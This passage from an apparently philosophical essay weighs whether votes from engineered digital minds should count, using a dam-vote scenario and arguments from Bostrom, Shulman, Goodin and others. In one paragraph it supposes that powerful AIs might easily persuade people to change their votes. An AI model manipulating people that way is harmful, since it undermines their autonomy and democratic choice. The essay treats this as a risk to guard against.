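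Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest that how a being acquired its preferences might also matter. Their Sun Probe is a conscious spacecraft whose makers built it to want to dive into the Sun and send back data. Second Probe comes to want the same thing, but only after growing up with robot parents, going to school and choosing a career in solar science. Schwitzgebel and Garza think Second Probe's choice is more autonomous because it had years to consider other ways of living.

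This would explain why raising children in a creed they can question is better than installing a desire before a mind has had any experience. But it does not support a rule that exempts all humans and no machines. Second Probe is a machine, and a child in a closed community may have less chance to reconsider her values than a mind whose makers left it free to do so.

Shulman and Bostrom consider other ways to defend special treatment for humans. States usually spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners, and many people think communities may favour their own members. But AIs that work as advisers, administrators or personal assistants may be more involved in a community than distant human strangers. Humans might also claim a larger share because they have more power, though that argument would favour AIs if they became more powerful than humans. Shulman and Bostrom urge people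 who take such positions to remember that others once used similar arguments to justify oppressing many human groups.

The exemption could also make ordinary people less safe. If only human votes count, a faction that wants more votes must change humans. Bostrom and Shulman expect that neurological technology will eventually allow fairly precise control of people's motives, and that powerful AIs might easily persuade people. The 40 would need to change only 11 of the residents, and a strict exemption would prevent officials from asking how it happened. The 40 could also create new human voters by editing embryos, although they would have to wait for the children to grow up.

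Bostrom and Shulman suggest several protections that do not discount anyone's vote. Society could restrict some kinds of mental modification, require stronger forms of consent, or give people AI guardians that help them deal with very persuasive systems. If somebody had already tampered with the 11, the community could offer to reverse the change and hold the vote again.

Neither precedent supports an exemption for humans. Harsanyi and Goodin designed their filters for human preferences, and the literature on adaptive preferences is also about humans. The exemption would therefore have to cover only the filter on engineered preferences. If it covered every filter, the spectators' wish to see the prisoner beaten would count in full again.

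### Agreeing on a rule in advance

If the 60 adopted any of these limits the day after the 40 unveiled their minds, they would seem to be trying to win the vote. The same limit would be easier to defend if both sides had accepted it before either knew who would benefit, as in Goodin's reciprocal forbearance. A limit accepted this way would be the closest to the laundering precedent. Bostrom and Shulman make a similar point about AIs that could settle factual disputes. People who believe they are right have reason to support such an AI before they learn whose beliefs it will confirm.

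If the whole community had agreed on vote-sharing years earlier, for example, the 40 could not complain that their opponents had invented the rule to defeat them. Without such a rule, the community might have to count the 30 minds this time and change the law for later votes. That would be fair to the minds, but the 60 would lose their valley. It might be better to postpone the dam decision until the two sides had agreed on a rule for all future questions.

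Announcing a rule in advance could also start a rush to create minds before it took effect. If the community said in January that minds created after June would add no votes, anyone with spare computers would have several months to make as many as possible. To prevent this, the rule would have to apply from the day it was announced.

Advance agreement works best when people don't know how a rule will affect them, but some of them will know. The religious community and its neighbours both know that the community has larger families. The neighbours could propose that no couple and their children should have more than four votes between them. The rule sounds general, but if no other couple has more than two children, it would affect only the religious families. Each of the eight families would lose two votes, so the dam's total would fall from 72 to 56 and the valley would win.

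Other people might agree too easily because they do not expect a rule to affect them. Hardly anyone believes that their own opinions come from propaganda, so a rule against counting such opinions could be very popular until officials began to apply it. The woman without electricity might support a rule against counting adaptive preferences without realising that officials would consider hers adaptive. In Goodin's example, by contrast, each religious group knows that it could be the one facing a ban.

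Shulman and Bostrom's test of whether people would accept the same restriction on themselves is useful here. A rule about the mass production of voters could pass, since many people would want one if a rich family could clone itself a thousand times before an election. A rule that discounted everyone whose opinions came from somebody else would probably fail once people realised how many of their own opinions came from others.

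Even a rule that passes this test should be open to revision. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many permanent choices early, especially ones that could mistakenly remove the will to reverse them. A permanent ban on votes for engineered minds would be particularly hard to correct, because the minds with the most reason to object could not vote on whether to keep it.
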